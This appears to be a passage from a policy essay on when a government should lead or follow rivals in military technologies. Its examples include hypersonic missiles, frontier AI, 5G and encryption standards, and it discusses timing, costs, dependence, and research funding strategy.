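Hypersonic missiles fly at more than five times the speed of sound and manoeuvre on the way. Ballistic missiles are at least as fast over long distances, but they follow a more predictable path.

China first tested a hypersonic glide vehicle in January 2014, and the Pentagon confirmed the test within days. In October 2019 China paraded the DF-17, a missile built around one. The US Army planned to field its own first hypersonic battery in 2023 but was still equipping it at the end of 2025. The United States noticed the technology almost immediately, but more than six years after the parade it had still not matched it.

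China's missiles would bring it a permanent gain only if they helped it win a war, for instance by keeping American ships and aircraft away long enough for it to take Taiwan. The last number in the test is therefore the time until such a war, which no weapons engineer can estimate. If it might be less than six years, the United States needs a faster response than matching the missiles.

Matching would be a poor response anyway, because an American hypersonic missile can't stop a Chinese one. An air force can spread its aircraft over more airfields, build shelters, buy decoys and jam the sensors that guide missiles to ships. These measures use existing technology and also help against ordinary missiles, of which China has far more. CNAS's *Defense Technology Strategy* (2020) describes how America's rivals responded to its precision weapons in much the same way, buying long-range missiles,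 air defences and anti-satellite weapons to reduce the American advantage.

The case for a counter is weaker if the counter has to shoot the missile down. In May 2023 a Patriot battery near Kyiv intercepted a Kinzhal, which Russia calls hypersonic. But the Kinzhal is essentially an air-launched ballistic missile, so the interception is weak evidence that glide vehicles can be intercepted. The Pentagon doesn't expect an interceptor designed for glide vehicles until well into the 2030s.

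A modest hypersonic programme is still justified, because some hypersonic missiles would be useful for hitting distant, well-defended targets and interceptor designers need realistic targets to test against. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2023 that hypersonic missiles would cost about a third more than ballistic missiles of the same range with manoeuvrable warheads. A government that only wants to strike distant, well-defended targets should therefore first check whether the ballistic missiles would do.

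### Frontier AI

Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months through 2025, counting from the release of the American model. American companies may also keep a model in-house for about two months before releasing it. If so, a follower that learns of a model only at its release would match it about nine months after the leader first had it.

| If the rival's gain becomes permanent after | Following is | Margin |
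|---|---|---|
| 36 months | Safe | 27 months to spare |
| 9 months | Borderline | None |
| 3 months | Unsafe | 6 months too late |

People who disagree about following in AI mostly give estimates within a few months of each other for the first two numbers. They differ on the remaining one. Someone who thinks armies need years to absorb a new model will put it near 36 months, while someone who expects AI to speed up its own development until the leader has a decisive strategic advantage will put it closer to three.

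Better intelligence alone would not settle whether to lead or follow. A follower that has three months to respond but needs seven would have to learn of the leader's advance at least four months before it happened. Even if a spy reported every new model on the day it finished training, the follower would be four months late.

The nine-month figure is for China, which is short of chips. The United States has much more compute, so it could probably match a rival faster if it ever chose to follow, and could therefore tolerate a somewhat shorter last number.

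A government can decide without settling the argument, because it needs only a rough probability that the gain would quickly become permanent. Suppose trying to lead would cost an extra $200 billion, permanent defeat would cost $5 trillion, and trying would cut the chance of defeat by half. Leading is worth the money if the chance of a quick, permanent gain is above 8 percent, since 8 percent of half of $5 trillion is $200 billion. If trying would cut the chance of defeat by only 2 percent, as it might for a mid-sized country, leading would not be worth the money even if a quick, permanent gain were certain, because 2 percent of $5 trillion is $100 billion. Such a country would do better to spend on defence or on an alliance with the leader.

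These figures are invented, and they leave out the extra danger of an accident when several countries race. An American or Chinese government that included that danger would need a probability above 8 percent before it raced.

The last number also varies between uses of AI. A hacker can make a permanent gain within hours by copying a weapon design, while an army makes no permanent gain by planning its supply convoys slightly better. A government could reasonably follow in most military uses but stay close to the frontier in hacking and defence against it. It can also begin part of its response early by repairing weak networks before any rival has a better model.

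### Costs the test leaves out

A country can pass the timing test and still regret following, because the test counts only losses that are permanent.

**Dependence on the leader.** A follower that buys the technology depends on the leader's goodwill, as Anthropic's foreign customers found in June 2026 when Washington briefly cut them off. Dependence is also risky when the leader is a rival whose products are in wide use. China prepared for 5G mobile networks years before the United States did, and Huawei won a large share of the world market. In 2020 Britain told its phone companies to remove Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of 2027. A customer can reverse this kind of dependence, but it has to pay for replacement equipment.

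Engineers who build one generation of a technology are better at building the next, as Lockheed's were when the company moved from the F-117 to the F-22. A country that sits out a generation will probably take longer to respond to the next one, so even if following is safe now, it can make following unsafe in ten years.

CNAS's *Taking the Helm* (2021), a proposal for an American technology strategy, calls the competition for skilled people truly zero-sum. When a researcher leaves a follower country for the leader's better laboratories, the leader gains the skills that the follower loses. The follower can slow these departures by paying researchers more, but that uses up some of the money it saved by following.

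Leaders tend to write the technical standards that everyone else builds to. NIST, the American standards agency, ran the ten-year process that produced the new encryption standards, and the June order tells the State Department to encourage other countries to adopt them. Followers benefit greatly from free, carefully tested algorithms, but they have to trust the country that chose them. In 2014 NIST withdrew an older standard for generating random numbers after documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the NSA had built a weakness into it.

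Cost favours the follower. Mansfield found that, for a sample of new products, imitators spent on average about 65 percent of what the pioneer spent. At that rate, following a $10 billion programme would save $3.5 billion. The follower must then subtract the cost of watching the leader and of keeping its own experts and factories ready. If those cost $1 billion, the saving falls to $2.5 billion, and a rushed response would reduce it further. Because the saving is more certain than the other factors in the decision, a finance ministry can easily give it too much weight.

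### Large bets and small hedges

No country can afford to lead in every technology. American defence research fell from 36 percent of the world's research spending in 1960 to 3.7 percent in 2016. In a 2020 CNAS paper, Paul Scharre and Ainikki Riikonen therefore advised the Pentagon to make a few large bets and a range of small hedges.

Most of the money would go to adapting digital technology from private companies, including AI, sensors and cyber tools, because it was improving by orders of magnitude. The Pentagon would pay for weapons with no civilian market, such as hypersonic missiles and lasers, only where they had a clear use, and would expect gains of perhaps 10 to 30 percent. It would also put small sums into "wild cards", technologies that seemed unlikely to mature soon but would change warfare if they did. These small investments pay for researchers who can give early warning, and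 they let the government expand the work quickly if the odds improve.

A government can afford to lead in only a few fields. Suppose it has $10 billion a year to spend across 24 fields, and that leading in a field costs $2 billion a year while a useful hedge costs $100 million. It can lead in four fields and hedge in the other 20. If it divided the money equally, each field would get about $420 million, roughly a fifth of what it needs to lead in any of them.

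A government needs a rule for when to turn a hedge into a bet. In 2020 Scharre and Riikonen listed artificial general intelligence as a wild card, alongside nanotechnology and brain-computer interfaces. Six years later many forecasters expected it within a few years, and private companies were spending more on AI than any defence ministry could. A small Pentagon programme could have tracked that change, but nobody would have been obliged to act on it without a trigger agreed in advance, like the tripwire described earlier.

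Large bets also need patience, which the Pentagon has often lacked. Michael Griffin, its head of research, changed his published list of priorities about four times between April 2018 and July 2020. Over a few years, the top priority was AI, hypersonic missiles, nuclear modernisation or microelectronics, depending on the defence leader.

Officials may find it even harder to admit where they mean to follow. The 2021 CNAS proposal sorts technologies into four groups, including "fast follower". It gives examples for the two groups in which the United States should be at or near the front, such as AI, quantum computing and biotechnology, but none for fast following. The 2020 White House strategy likewise gave no examples for its lowest tier. A government that won't name the fields in which it follows can't check whether anyone is watching those fields or preparing a response.

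### What a follower has to keep going

A follower has to keep funding basic research across many fields, since nobody can predict where the next important advance will come from. The 2021 CNAS proposal treats this funding as insurance and also calls for permanent staff to scan for new technologies, make forecasts and compare American progress with that of rivals. Such funding is expensive. The proposal's target was to raise total federal research spending from about 0.7 percent of national income in 2018 to 2 percent by 2030, but that was for a country that meant to remain the world's leading technological power.

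A government also has to keep enough industry to respond when another country pulls ahead. In the late 1980s the American share of world semiconductor production fell below 40 percent, from about 60 percent in the 1970s, as Japanese companies advanced. In 1987 the government joined 14 American chip companies in a research consortium, SEMATECH, and over eight years it contributed about $870 million, which the companies matched. By the mid-1990s the United States was a leader again. Nobody knows how much of the recovery was due to SEMATECH, but it could have done little if the 14 companies had already closed.

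Finally, a follower can shorten its response by building systems that are easy to change. Vought's memorandum tells agencies to make their systems "cryptographically agile", meaning that staff can switch encryption methods without rewriting the software. Agencies must also list where they use encryption, so they know what to replace. An agency that had done both ten years ago could now replace its encryption in much less than four years, so its y in Mosca's inequality would be smaller.
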